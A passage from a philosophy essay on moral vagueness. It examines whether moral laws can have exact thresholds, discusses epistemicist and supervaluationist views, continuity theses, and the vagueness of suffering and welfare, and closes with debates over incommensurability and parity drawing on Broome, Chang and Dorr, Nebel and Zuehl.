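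Sud has shown that the three claims are consistent, which matters because many arguments assume that they are not. But a non-naturalist may find that, though she can still say badness is fundamental, she has lost much of what she meant by it. Of the exact properties Bad₂₅₀ and Bad₃₄₀, Mara's deadline has only the first. On Sud's view, someone can use "perfectly natural" to pick out either property without making a mistake. A robust realist wanted the world to single out one property as the one that matters, and here it does not. If she insists that it does, she must accept either an unsettled law or an exact law that nobody has managed to state.

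## Could the true principles be precise after all?

At the start of the eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke thought that the true principles were precise. In a passage that Dougherty quotes, he compared right and wrong to white and black. Two colours can blend so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot tell where one ends and the other begins, yet white and black differ as much as any colours can. Clarke thought the exact limits of right and wrong could likewise be hard to find, though only in a few odd cases. He thought the difficulty lay in us, and that right and wrong themselves remain entirely different.

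We can think of suffering in the same way. Suppose the basic law is that whatever causes an ache numbered 300 or higher is to that extent bad, and that causing a milder ache doesn't make anything bad. Mara's ache is number 300, so her deadline was bad. Its badness has a determinate full ground in this law and the exact character of her ache. The conflict between a vague antecedent and a sharp verdict disappears because the antecedent is sharp too. "Suffering is bad" is then a rough version of the law that people can remember and teach.

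The principle could also do without a cutoff. It might say that the more suffering something causes, the worse it is, using a quantity in place of a condition that a thing either meets or fails.

### Hidden lines

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that people who believe in hidden cut-offs must above all make it credible that the cut-offs exist, and explain why we cannot locate them and don't even have a clear idea of what locating one would involve.

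The usual argument that sharp lines exist comes from the sorites, since in ordinary logic there has to be a mildest ache that counts as suffering. Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, gives another argument, that opponents of epistemicism need sharp lines too. If usage leaves every line from 200 to 400 admissible and rules out the rest, the range of admissible lines itself has sharp boundaries. It is no easier to believe that people's use of "suffering" fixes that range than that it fixes a line at 300.

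Williamson has the best-known answer to Wright's second demand. It relies on the safety condition, which says that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose someone correctly judges that to be bald is to have fewer than 3,832 hairs. If people had used the word "bald" slightly differently, it would have meant having fewer than 3,831 hairs, and a judgement made in the same words would have been false. So the person has made a lucky guess. As MacFarlane puts it, meaning depends on use in a way too complex for anyone to survey, so any belief about exactly where a threshold lies could easily have been wrong.

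Suppose the line for "suffering" is at 300, but small changes in usage could have put it anywhere from 200 to 400. If we say that Mara is suffering, what we say is true, but we could not know it, because the same words would have been false if the line had been at 301. We can know that ache 450 is suffering, because it counts wherever the line could easily have been. The theory therefore explains why some cases are clear and others are not, and every sentence is still either true or false.

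Williamson's account also explains what distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of ignorance. Nobody knows how many stars there are, but that isn't because "star" is vague. On his account, ignorance is due to vagueness when it comes from the instability of a word's meaning.

### What a moral realist can borrow

Schoenfield argues that robust realists cannot use this answer for moral words, because it requires the reference of "permissible" to shift with small changes in usage. She has already rejected such shifts, since they would let a linguistic anthropologist settle Cheryl's question about abortion. She therefore looks for another reason why moral cut-offs would be unknowable.

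Roy Sorensen once suggested that epistemicists don't need to give a reason for our ignorance of the cut-offs. But then they can't explain why we can't state the cut-offs, or how vagueness differs from our ignorance about the stars. Sorensen later proposed that borderline truths have no truthmakers: nothing in the world makes them true. We know contingent truths through causal connections with whatever makes them true, so we cannot know borderline truths if nothing makes them true.

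Schoenfield has three objections to extending this proposal to morality. First, it applies only to contingent truths, whereas moral truths are plausibly necessary. Second, realists don't think we learn about morality through causal contact with truthmakers, so a missing truthmaker would not explain our ignorance of a moral truth. Third, the proposal makes some moral facts unknowable in principle, though she admits that realists disagree about whether this is possible. Bridge-law non-naturalists have a more direct reason to reject it, since a moral truth grounded in a natural fact and a law has something that makes it true.

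A third explanation starts from the way mathematicians say "let *n* be some natural number". Wylie Breckenridge and Ofra Magidor think that *n* then refers to one particular number, although nothing explains why it refers to that one. Magidor and Stephen Kearns have some sympathy for a similar account of vague words, on which a word like "bald" stands for one exact property, as if chosen at random. As they point out, this doesn't explain what is special about vagueness, because nothing is vague in the mathematician's case. Schoenfield adds that the account doesn't help realists. If nobody could ever find out which property a word stands for, some moral facts are unknowable in principle. If somebody could, Cheryl might settle her question by finding out, but it is unclear why a random choice of meaning should give her any reason to have an abortion or not to.

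A realist could also hold that there is an exact line between permissible and impermissible acts, that our word "permissible" reliably picks it out, and that we don't know where it is. Schoenfield replies that this is not an account of moral vagueness, because it implies that there is no moral vagueness.

### Hawthorne's defence

Hawthorne (2022) gives the fullest reply to these arguments in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*. He thinks the story about the anthropologist rests on a misunderstanding of Williamson, who explicitly denied that there is an algorithm for working out meaning from usage. Survey data would therefore leave a borderline case as unclear as before. A superhuman being who knew exactly how reference depends on microphysical facts could settle the matter. But if Cheryl were convinced she was dealing with such a being, it would not be strange for her to accept its answer.

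Like Abasnezhad's point, this leaves out clear cases, and Cheryl's turns out to be one. Hawthorne's further reply, which covers clear cases, is that even if the anthropologist could tell Cheryl which property "permissible" stands for, that wouldn't settle whether her abortion has it. This helps non-naturalists more than naturalists, because Cheryl could use a calendar to check for a natural property, such as happening before the 160th day, but would still have a moral question to answer if the property is irreducibly normative. However, non-naturalists who give this reply and also hold that what "permissible" stands for can shift must believe in a range of slightly different permissibilities for it to shift between, which was the main drawback of Sud's view.

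Hawthorne contrasts the shifting view with one he calls "classical magnets", on which a single special property acts as a reference magnet for "permissible". He agrees with Schoenfield that, on this view, "permissible" is not vague if Williamson is right about what vagueness is. Darryl cannot tell to the second how long he may look away from his daughter, but Hawthorne calls this "plain old ignorance". He compares it to our ignorance about which creatures are conscious. Many people think that creatures that feel something really differ from those that don't, even if we can't always detect the difference.

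The same diagnosis applies to *Vagueness about moral obligation* (Pruss 2021), whose argument allowed only vagueness that comes from ignorance. If "obligation" has to stand for the one property that overrides all others, a small change in usage presumably wouldn't make it stand for a different property. The argument therefore also rules out Williamson's kind of vagueness, and Darryl is just ignorant.

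It doesn't matter to bridge-law non-naturalists if this kind of ignorance isn't really vagueness. They wanted to know whether the laws could be exact, and on this view they are. But they still lack a good answer to Wright's second demand. Hawthorne says that we cannot see exactly where permissibility begins and ends for the same sort of reason that we cannot see a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. But we know what it would take to measure the rod better, whereas we have no idea how to detect permissibility better, unless it is by more of the same moral reflection with which we now fail to find the line.

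### Moral truths that nobody can know

If there is an exact line, Darryl has obligations that he cannot know about. Dougherty asks how many cents someone must be willing to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual. It is hard to imagine that there is an exact minimum, and harder to imagine knowing it. Many philosophers think that moral facts must be able to guide action, and a fact nobody can know seems unable to do so. Constantinescu makes a version of this objection by requiring that reasons be knowable.

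Hawthorne replies that almost everyone has to accept unknowable moral truths. His argument needs neither the word "sharp" nor any theory of vagueness.

1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. So there is a number *n* such that he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1 seconds.
4. There is no number of which any human being can know that it is such an *n*.
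5. So there is a moral truth that no human being can know.

Steps 1 and 2 are banal, and anyone who doubts step 4 can rerun the argument with nanoseconds. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by ordinary logic, which supervaluationists accept as much as epistemicists do. Some philosophers, including Wright, use a weaker logic in which one can accept that not every permissible second is followed by another without having to accept that there is a last permissible second. Hawthorne thinks that changing logic because of cases like Darryl's is an overreaction, and notes that Dougherty and Constantinescu don't say which logic they would use instead.

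This shows that the complaint cannot rest on a general ban on unknowable moral truths, but a narrower version survives. If the law is exact, there is a particular second after which Darryl does wrong, and it seems unfair that he could not have known which one, however careful he was. Supervaluationists avoid this problem because they hold that it is indeterminate which second is the last permissible one, so there is no further fact for Darryl to be ignorant of.

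Still, the exact line can affect what Darryl should do. He can know there is a serious chance that forty seconds is too long, worry about it, and look up after twenty to be safe. Hawthorne grants that a person's own reason for acting has to be something she knows. But a fact can matter to someone's plans in many other ways, and he sees no good argument that moral facts must be able to matter in that particular way. Cheryl's long deliberation is harder to make sense of. If she knows that her case is borderline, she also knows that she won't find the answer, so there is little point in continuing to look for it, though she can reasonably remain afraid that the abortion is wrong.

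### Is an exact threshold arbitrary?

Someone who accepts unknowable obligations may still object to the number. Why should it be 300 and not 299? This objection is familiar from the debate about threshold deontology. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Absolute deontology implies that one may never harm one person for the sake of others, however many lives are at stake and however small the harm. Threshold deontologists avoid this implication by allowing the harm once enough is at stake. Schoenfield reports Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander's objection that any such threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary.

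Take her example of amputating one person's arm to save others, and suppose that it becomes permissible at 41 lives. The number need not be a basic part of morality. Perhaps the prohibition has a certain weight *w*, and each life saved has a weight *v* on the other side, so that saving *n* lives justifies the amputation if and only if

*n* × *v* > *w*

If *w* is 40.5 times *v*, the threshold is 41. This is no more mysterious than needing 41 one-kilogram bags to outweigh a 40.5-kilogram stone.

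But the ratio of 40.5 now needs an explanation, and it is hard to imagine one. Bridge-law non-naturalists may reply that basic laws have no explanation. They already compare moral laws to physical laws, which contain constants that nothing seems to explain. This reply has some force, but physicists can measure the strength of gravity and have strong evidence that it has some particular value. Our evidence about amputation is that one life is too few and a billion are enough. It is fairly easy to accept that nothing further explains why suffering is bad, but much harder to accept this about why 40 lives are too few and 41 are enough.

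The objection applies beyond deontology, since anyone who agrees with steps 1 and 2 about Darryl has to accept some last permissible second. An ontic account of vagueness can make this easier to accept, and Schoenfield suggests that if moral vagueness is ontic, it isn't clear that the deontologist's threshold exists. That seems too strong for theories like Richardson's, on which it is determinate that there is a threshold, because every way of making the world precise contains one somewhere. But no particular number has a special status on such theories, so nobody has to explain what is special about 41. The charge of arbitrariness is strongest against people who think the true principles are precise.

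### The more suffering, the worse

The alternative is to restate the principle in degrees. Suppose for now that an ache's number measures how much suffering it involves. Three principles could then assign amounts of badness to the deadlines that cause these aches. Under the first, a deadline is bad only if its ache is number 300 or higher, and its badness then equals the ache's number. Under the second, a deadline is bad only by the amount its ache's number exceeds 300. Under the third, every deadline's badness equals its ache's number.

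| Ache caused | Jump at 300 | Excess over 300 | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0 | 299 |
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 301 | 301 | 1 | 301 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

Nobody can feel the difference between aches 299 and 300. On the principle with a jump, a deadline that causes ache 299 is not bad at all, but one that causes ache 300 is nearly a third as bad as one that causes agony. On the whole-number principle, the deadline that causes ache 300 is worse by a single unit.

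The principle about excess, in the middle column, has an exact and unexplained line but no jump. A deadline that causes ache 301 is bad and one that causes ache 300 isn't, but the first is only slightly worse. So we should distinguish the complaint that an exact principle must put its threshold somewhere in particular from the complaint that a great deal changes when we cross it. A principle without jumps avoids only the second complaint.

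### Hawthorne on continuity

Hawthorne gives a more exact version of the idea that small natural differences cannot make large moral ones. He avoids the word "small" because it is unclear what it would mean for a difference in height to be as small as a difference in moral worth. He instead states what he calls continuity theses. One is that if a series of possible worlds varies continuously in its microphysical features, then its moral value, if it varies at all, also varies continuously. For example, if the only thing that changes is the height of a man called Jones, and he grows without any jumps, then any change in the world's value must also happen without jumps. Hawthorne states similar theses about how meaningful a person's life is, how much admiration is fitting for her, and how valuable a moment in time is. For a scale with a limited number of levels, the thesis is that one cannot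 get from one level to another without passing through those between.

Some cases seem to refute these theses. If the only living creature in a world dies, it is natural to think that the world's value drops abruptly at the moment of death. But the line between life and death is vague, and if none of the many places to draw it is special, it is more plausible that the value falls along a steep curve. Hawthorne thinks the same about love. In a series of possible people that runs by tiny steps from someone who loves another person to someone who loves nobody, moral worth need not drop suddenly at any point.

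Consciousness may be an exception. If there is a last moment at which a dying person feels anything, and this moment marks a real division in nature, a tiny physical change could make a large moral difference. People who believe this can restrict the thesis to series that vary continuously in both their physical and conscious features.

Continuity is harder to maintain for "permissible", and whether to accept it depends on which of the two kinds of epistemicism discussed earlier one adopts. If permissibility is a special property that keeps the reference of our word fixed, we would naturally expect an abrupt change where it ends. But if the word could easily have stood for any of many neighbouring properties, the boundary of the one it does stand for is no more special than theirs, and there is little reason for anything important to change there. So the view that suits non-naturalists best,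 an exact law about a metaphysically special property, also makes jumps hardest to avoid.

Hawthorne thinks one could defend jumps. Someone might say that the whole point of the word "evil" is to mark people who deserve a significantly different response. The fitting degree of hatred would then jump where evil begins, and if usage moved the boundary of "evil", it would also change what we mean by "fitting" to match. He doubts this defense because of a less serious case. A man who wants a fantastic kitchen improves his own bit by bit over the years, until a little extra sparkle makes it fantastic. It would be silly for him to regret missing the exact moment when a sudden leap in pride was fitting. Parents who watch their child slowly become evil seem to be in a similar position.

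Any jump at the edge of permissibility might also be small. If Darryl looks up just before the limit, he has done something that, for all he knew, was wrong. He may also lack the firm disposition to avoid such acts that a good parent should have. Looking up then is nearly as bad as looking up just after the limit, when he still doesn't know that he is doing wrong. Hawthorne leaves the question open, which seems right, because his examples make jumps look unattractive but do not show that there are none.

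Continuity counts against the view that the line itself is what matters. Dougherty observes that, on an epistemic account, there is a pair of embryos that differ only microscopically, yet it is permissible to end the life of one to save a cat and impermissible to end the life of the other. It may then be hard to keep thinking that there is a huge moral difference between permissible and impermissible killing. If the important quantities vary continuously, we should care less about which side of the line an act is on and more about how bad it is.

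### What degrees leave vague

The restated principle is only as exact as its scale, and suffering has several dimensions, which is easy to miss when Mara's aches are given numbers. Dougherty gives the example of two men, Alfred, who has 1,000 hairs spread over his head, and Bert, who has 1,500 clustered above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder. It can likewise be vague which of two deadlines caused more suffering. Suppose the first causes a pain of strength 8 that lasts 10 minutes, and the second causes a pain of strength 2 that lasts an hour. If we multiply strength by minutes, the totals are 80 and 120, so the second caused more suffering. If we square the strength first, because intense pain seems to matter out of proportion, the totals are 640 and 240, so the first caused more. Neither formula clearly conflicts with the meaning of "more suffering".

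The earlier argument about two-way laws also applies here. Suppose it is determinate that one thing is worse than another in this respect if and only if it causes more suffering. Then borderline cases of "more suffering" are borderline cases of "worse". Many comparisons are still determinate. For example, a pain that is both stronger and longer than another involves more suffering on either formula.

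The scale also needs a zero. We can compare two aches of the same person without one, because moving the zero changes both numbers equally. But we need it to say whether an ache is bad at all, and often to compare groups of different sizes. Suppose a thousand people each have an ache of 8 and one person has an ache of 1,000. If suffering begins above 5, the thousand have 3 units each, or 3,000 in total, and the one person has 995. If it begins above 10, the thousand have none and the one person has 990. So we still have to decide where suffering begins, and the answer can change which group suffers more in total. We could set the zero at no ache at all, but then the principle would be about aches rather than suffering, and it would count a trace of stiffness as slightly bad.

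Finally, a scale of suffering does not determine which creatures belong on it. If it is unclear whether a snail feels anything, asking how *much* it suffers won't help, because every answer above zero assumes that it feels something. If consciousness has a real but hidden boundary, as Hawthorne thinks it might, then we simply don't know whether the snail feels anything. Otherwise, there may be no fact about whether its suffering counts for a little or not at all.

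These gaps matter for hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we must always do whatever produces the most pleasure, with pain counting against it. It seems the best candidate for an exact moral theory, because it draws the line between right and wrong at the best option rather than at an arbitrary point. But Schoenfield exempted it from moral vagueness only on the condition that it is never vague which outcome contains the most pleasure. Given the two formulas for pain, this condition is hard to believe, and the theory takes on all the vagueness of the quantity it tells us to maximise.

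### Doing without "permissible"

Scalar theories go further. They rank acts by how much better or worse they are than one another, but do not classify any as permissible or required. Darryl can use a scalar theory to work out which length of time would be best, given the risk to his daughter and the importance of his phone call, and how much worse each other length would be. He seems to need nothing else to decide what to do.

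It is less clear that other people can do without the word "permissible". A court has to convict or acquit, and friends have to decide whether there is anything to forgive and, if so, whether to forgive it. Scalar theorists can reply that we may draw lines for such purposes, as a clinic might rule that suffering begins at ache 250, and that some lines work better than others. We could then use "permissible" much as we use "tall", and it would no longer matter if its meaning shifted with usage. An anthropologist could tell Cheryl whether the word applies to her abortion, but that would not tell her how bad the abortion is, which would be the only moral question left.

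Non-naturalists might also like this picture because its basic laws would make one quantity depend on another, as the laws of physics usually do, instead of having the form "whatever is F is G". But the picture leaves out something that most people believe. Cutting off someone's arm without good enough reason seems to be *wrong*, not just ranked some way below the best act. If the picture were right, Clarke would be mistaken in thinking that right and wrong differ in kind.

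Scalar theories, Schoenfield's other exception, do not escape vagueness even with this concession. When she discusses Wedgwood, she treats it as vague how many lives an amputation must save to be better than letting people die. A scalar theory that counts both harms and lives needs a ratio for how many lives outweigh an arm, so it faces the same problem of an unexplained ratio of 40.5.

The suffering principle has the same problem if anything else is bad too. "The more suffering, the worse" is enough to rank two deadlines that differ only in the aches they cause, but not to settle whether causing ache 300 is worse than breaking a promise to give Mara no deadlines that week. If broken promises are also bad, either there is a mildest ache that is worse to cause than this promise is to break, or it is indeterminate which ache that is. Only a theory on which suffering is the sole bad thing can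 avoid weighing suffering against other bad things, and it still needs a way to weigh the strength of suffering against its duration.

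## How is welfare vague, and what does this do to comparisons?

Welfare is how well someone's life goes for them. Suffering lowers it, and pleasure, getting what one wants and being satisfied with one's life may all raise it, so there are many things to weigh besides the strength of a pain against its duration. When we say one person is better off than another, it can be vague whether both have welfare at all, which of their states count towards it, how intense those states are, and how much each kind of state matters compared with the others.

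### Who has welfare?

Plausibly, only conscious beings have welfare, where a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. If so, and if a snail is a borderline case of consciousness, then the snail does not determinately have welfare. But philosophers disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that consciousness can have borderline cases. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or some systems are borderline cases. Hardly anyone believes that nothing is conscious or that everything is. A sharp line is also hard to believe in, because brains seem to differ only by small degrees from one species to the next, or from one moment to the next as a fetus grows or a sleeper wakes.

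Michael Tye and others find borderline consciousness inconceivable. A sensation can be on the border between pain and pressure, but then there is already something it is like to have it. A very faint ache is still an ache that someone feels. Schwitzgebel replies that this sets the wrong standard. To imagine borderline consciousness from the inside, we would have to imagine what it is like, and then we would be imagining a clearly conscious state. We would therefore fail even if borderline consciousness were common.

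This seems a good reply, and Tye's own position shows how hard it is to maintain that consciousness is sharp. If it is sharp, it seems to have appeared all at once at some point in evolution. To avoid this conclusion, Tye suggests that the basic ingredient of consciousness is already present in the fundamental particles of matter. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than borderline consciousness has some reason to distrust the intuition that consciousness is sharp.

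Vagueness in "conscious" can affect comparisons even when all the numbers are exact. Suppose a gardener can put down pellets that will cause each of 1,000 snails 0.01 units of suffering, if snails feel anything. Or she can pick the snails off by hand, which will cause her 5 units of suffering. If we make "conscious" exact in a way that includes snails, the pellets cause 10 units of suffering, which is more than picking causes. If we make it exact in a way that excludes them, the pellets cause none, so picking causes more. If both kinds of definition are admissible, it is indeterminate which option causes more suffering.

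### States, intensities and weights

Even if we know who has welfare, it can be vague who has more of it. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, compares "better than" with "hairier than". It can be vague how many hairs are on a head, because some are half detached, and there is also the question of how to weigh their number against their distribution. Likewise, it can be vague whether a life contains a particular good, how different goods weigh against each other, and perhaps which things are good.

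Suppose Mara says she is proud of her work if someone asks, but never thinks about it otherwise. It may be unclear whether this is satisfaction with her life or just a polite answer. If she thinks back to a holiday with a friend she has since lost, it may be unclear whether her bittersweet feeling is a pleasure. And if she rates her enjoyment of dinner at 6 out of 10, there may be nothing about the enjoyment that makes 6 a better answer than 6.2. In an ordinary measurement error, by contrast, there is an exact figure and we have missed it.

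The following example leaves these problems aside and looks only at the weights. Mara is choosing between three ways of spending the next year. She could take an easy job with friends (A), start a demanding course (B) or stay where she is (C). We can score each year for pleasure and for life satisfaction, in that order, and the scores are exact: A is (8, 4), B is (5, 6) and C is (4, 4). Her welfare is

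*w* × pleasure + (1 − *w*) × life satisfaction

where *w* is the weight of pleasure. Every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible. Suppose also that the easy job might come with a better office, which would raise its pleasure score by half a point. Call this improved year A+, with scores (8.5, 4).

| Weight of pleasure | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.35 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
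| 0.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 7.15 | 5.3 | 4 |

A and B are better than C on every admissible weight, so both are determinately better than C. A comes to 4 + 4*w* and B to 6 − *w*, so A is better than B only if *w* is more than 0.4. Some admissible weights are above 0.4 and some are below, so it is indeterminate which is better. A+ comes to 4 + 4.5*w*, which is always more than A. But A+ is better than B only if *w* is more than 4/11, or about 0.36, so it is still not determinately better than B.

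### The small improvement argument

Philosophers call two options incommensurate (or "incomparable", though usage varies) when neither seems better but they don't seem equally good. The usual reason for denying that they are equally good is the small improvement argument. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) illustrates it with Ruth Chang's example, based on one by Joseph Raz, of careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer. Neither career seems better, and paying the clarinettist ten dollars more doesn't seem to make music the better career. The argument applies to Mara's years as follows.

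1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The argument is valid because, if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Its first premise and conclusion imply that A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor equally as good as B.

But in Mara's case the premises are never all true, because the first is true only if *w* is exactly 0.4 and the third only if *w* is at most 4/11. These two premises are tempting because they are easy to confuse with two true claims, that neither A nor B is *determinately* better and that A+ is not *determinately* better than B. Those claims imply only that A and B are not determinately equally good. It may still be determinate that A is either better than B, worse than B or equally good. This is so in the example, since one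 of the three holds for every weight.

### Broome on incommensurability

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that all incommensurability of value is "soft", meaning that it consists entirely of vagueness. It would be "hard" if, *determinately*, neither of two things was better than the other and they were not equally good.

We can see the difference by varying the pleasure in Mara's easy year while keeping its satisfaction score at 4. Below a pleasure score of about 5.86, the easy year is determinately worse than the course. Above about 9.67, it is determinately better. In between, it is indeterminate which is better. Someone who believes in hard incommensurability thinks there is also a zone in the middle, say from 7 to 8.5, with vague borders on either side, in which the easy year is determinately neither better nor worse than the course, nor equally good.

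Broome used to rule this out with what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if X is determinately not better than Y, but Y is not determinately not better than X, then Y is determinately better than X. At the upper border, the course would be determinately not better than the easy year, while it would be borderline whether the easy year was better than the course. The easy year would then have a higher standing, and it is puzzling why that wouldn't make it better. The principle implies that it would. It is meant to hold for other comparatives too, such as "redder than".

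Broome has since accepted that Luke Elson refuted this principle. In Elson's counterexample, he would rather spend his holiday in any large country than in any country that isn't large, and has no other preferences about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is not large. Ireland is therefore determinately not a better destination than France, but it is borderline whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is determinately better, which would require France to be determinately large.

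Broome thinks the principle may still be true in common cases, since Elson's preferences are contrived. But Dorr and his co-authors have a counterexample with an ordinary comparative, "heavier than". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is borderline whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The bronze without the crown is determinately not heavier than the statue, but it is borderline whether the statue is heavier than that bronze. The principle implies that the statue is heavier, so some of the crown must be part of the statue. If we instead compare the statue with the bronze including the crown, the same reasoning implies that some of the crown is not part of the statue. It is absurd to infer from the half-finished soldering that some but not all of the crown belongs to the statue.

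Broome now relies more on the idea that incommensurability comes in degrees. A is better than B on three-quarters of the range of weights, and A+ on about 84 per cent. Neither is determinately better than B, but A+ comes closer. In a zone of hard incommensurability, every option is determinately not better than B, so the options do not differ in that respect. Broome admits that a defender of hard incommensurability could introduce degrees in some other way. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and describes a formal model that contains both. These considerations make the vagueness view simpler than its rivals but do not show that hard incommensurability is impossible.

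### Adding a life

Vagueness also affects comparisons between populations of different sizes. Many people think that adding a person with a fairly good life makes the world neither better nor worse. If this means the world stays exactly as good, it can be true at only one level of lifetime welfare. If it were true at both level 3 and level 4, adding a person at level 3 would be exactly as good as adding the same person at level 4, but the life at level 4 is better.

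As Thomas mentions, Broome combined vagueness with a critical-level theory of population ethics. On such a theory, adding a life at level *u* changes the value of the world by *u* − *n*, where *n* is the neutral level. Broome thinks there is just one neutral level, but its location is vague. Suppose every *n* from 2 to 5 is admissible. Then adding a life at level 6 is determinately good, and adding one at level 1 is determinately bad. Adding a life at level 4 changes the world's value by between −1 and +2, depending on *n*, so it is indeterminate whether adding it is good or bad. This is the same pattern as with A, A+ and B, since adding a life at level 4 is determinately better than adding one at level 3, but neither is determinately better than adding nobody.

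This explains why it can seem neutral to add lives across a whole range of levels, but it has the awkward consequence that a loss to existing people may not make things determinately worse if lives are also added. Suppose that adding a life at level 4 would also lower an existing person's welfare by 1 unit. If the added life made no difference, the loss would make things worse. But the total change is 3 − *n*, which ranges from +1 to −2, so the result is not determinately worse. If we add a thousand such lives, the change before any losses is between +2,000 and −1,000, so even a loss of 1,500 units to existing people would not make things determinately worse. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" when it can offset losses in this way. His view at least explains why this happens. If the neutral level is anywhere below 4, the new lives are good, and enough of them can make up for a loss.

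### The case for full comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl think that comparability is part of the logic of comparative words. According to their principle, Comparability, if *x* is at least as *F* as itself and *y* is at least as *F* as itself, then either *x* is at least as *F* as *y* or *y* is at least as *F* as *x*. The opening condition sets aside questions such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.

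Their evidence comes from inferences that seem valid to ordinary speakers. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is at least as good. If the two papers could be incomparable, both inferences could have a true premise and a false conclusion. Speakers don't treat every relation this way, since nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

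An opponent could say that comparative sentences presuppose comparability, much as "Ryan's Ferrari broke down" presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. The inferences would then seem valid only because we take comparability for granted. But a presupposition usually remains when the sentence is put after "if". For example, "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still suggests that he has one. By contrast, "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" doesn't have to suggest anything about whether the papers are comparable.

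Comparability doesn't imply that we can always tell which of two things is better, or even that there is a determinate answer. Dorr and his co-authors suggest that apparent violations are borderline cases. In Mara's example, on every weight, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. This isn't independent evidence for Comparability, because the example assumes that every admissible measure gives each year a single number.

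Some phrases seem to violate the principle. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying but less entertaining than *The Lord of the Rings*, in which case neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. If "at least as well off" meant "with at least as much pleasure and at least as much life satisfaction", A and B would be incomparable in the same way. Dorr and his co-authors reply that "more edifying and entertaining" is not a genuine comparative, since it breaks other rules that nearly everyone accepts. "Better off" seems to be a genuine comparative, as we also say that people are well off or very well off.

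Other arguments against incomparability rely on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. It implies that if two things are incomparable, either both are good or neither is. So if a chain of incomparable pairs led from an excellent year to a dreadful one, either both years would be good or neither would. Risberg and Carlsson reply to these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) and maintain that things can be incomparable in value.

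The inferences about papers are good evidence about the English word "better". They are weaker evidence about what matters when Mara chooses a year, because someone could grant that "better" obeys Comparability but hold that the word doesn't express the important relation between her options. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume Comparability in a companion paper and draw further controversial conclusions from it. They note there that people who dislike those conclusions may treat them as reasons to reject the principle.

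### Chang's first objection: stipulation leaves a question open

Ruth Chang thinks that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. Careers in investment banking and interior design, for example, might be comparable and roughly similar in value, even though neither is better and they are not equally good. If so, Comparability in the sense of Dorr and his co-authors would be false. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang gives two arguments that such cases are not cases of vagueness.

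According to one argument, if it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can resolve the matter by arbitrarily stipulating that he is. But if we arbitrarily stipulate that banking is the better career, how the two careers compare remains an open question. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder".

J. Robert G. Williams and Constantinescu suggest that the question seems open only because so much is at stake, or because we are anxious or know that others might stipulate differently. Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling, and that it exists even when the stakes are low. For example, a teacher may have to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. If she stipulates that Timmy's is more beautiful and thinks no more about it, she still hasn't settled how the two compare.

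Constantinescu also suggests that stipulation fails because the question is normative, which seems a better reply. Chang agrees that normative terms can be vague, and her example is a pile of excrement to which someone adds Chanel No. 5 drop by drop until it no longer smells disgusting. Mara's ache is an equally ordinary borderline case, and stipulation leaves a question open there too. A clinic can rule that ache 300 counts as suffering without settling whether it was bad to give Mara that deadline.

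The reply is even stronger if the vagueness is in the world. Chang says we can then stipulate which of several fully determinate worlds is actual. But if it is indeterminate in the world itself whether A is better than B, our stipulation can't make it determinate.

Chang responds that if stipulation can't resolve a hard case, vagueness no longer helps explain it. But vagueness still explains why A+ can be determinately better than A without being determinately better than B, and why there is no clear point at which a better office and a few more perks would make the easy job the better choice. Parity can also explain the first fact, so it remains a rival explanation, but the argument from stipulation doesn't refute the vagueness view.

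### Chang's second objection: normative leakage

Suppose Mara can have A+ or B and chooses B. The next day someone offers her A, the easy job without the better office, and she switches to it. She has ended up with A when she could have had A+, which is determinately better. Chang calls this kind of loss "normative leakage".

On the vagueness view, Mara determinately made a mistake, because she made one on every admissible weight. If *w* is more than 4/11, A+ is better than B and she was wrong to turn down A+. If *w* is 4/11 or less, B is better than A and she was wrong to switch. If *w* is between 4/11 and 0.4, both choices were mistakes. But it is indeterminate which of her choices was mistaken. Broome reaches the same result about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between looking after his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. In Broome's version,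 the student turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain and then accepts a more dangerous one.

On the vagueness view, something is wrong here. Broome thinks this counts in favour of the view, but Chang thinks it counts against it. She imagines an Easy World, where it is always obvious which option is better or that two are equally good. People there would never have to decide for themselves what to pursue, because reasons would dictate everything. In our world, hard choices let people change direction, even at some loss, without making a mistake. Someone who gives up interior design for a banking job that no longer comes with a bonus needn't have been irrational at any point.

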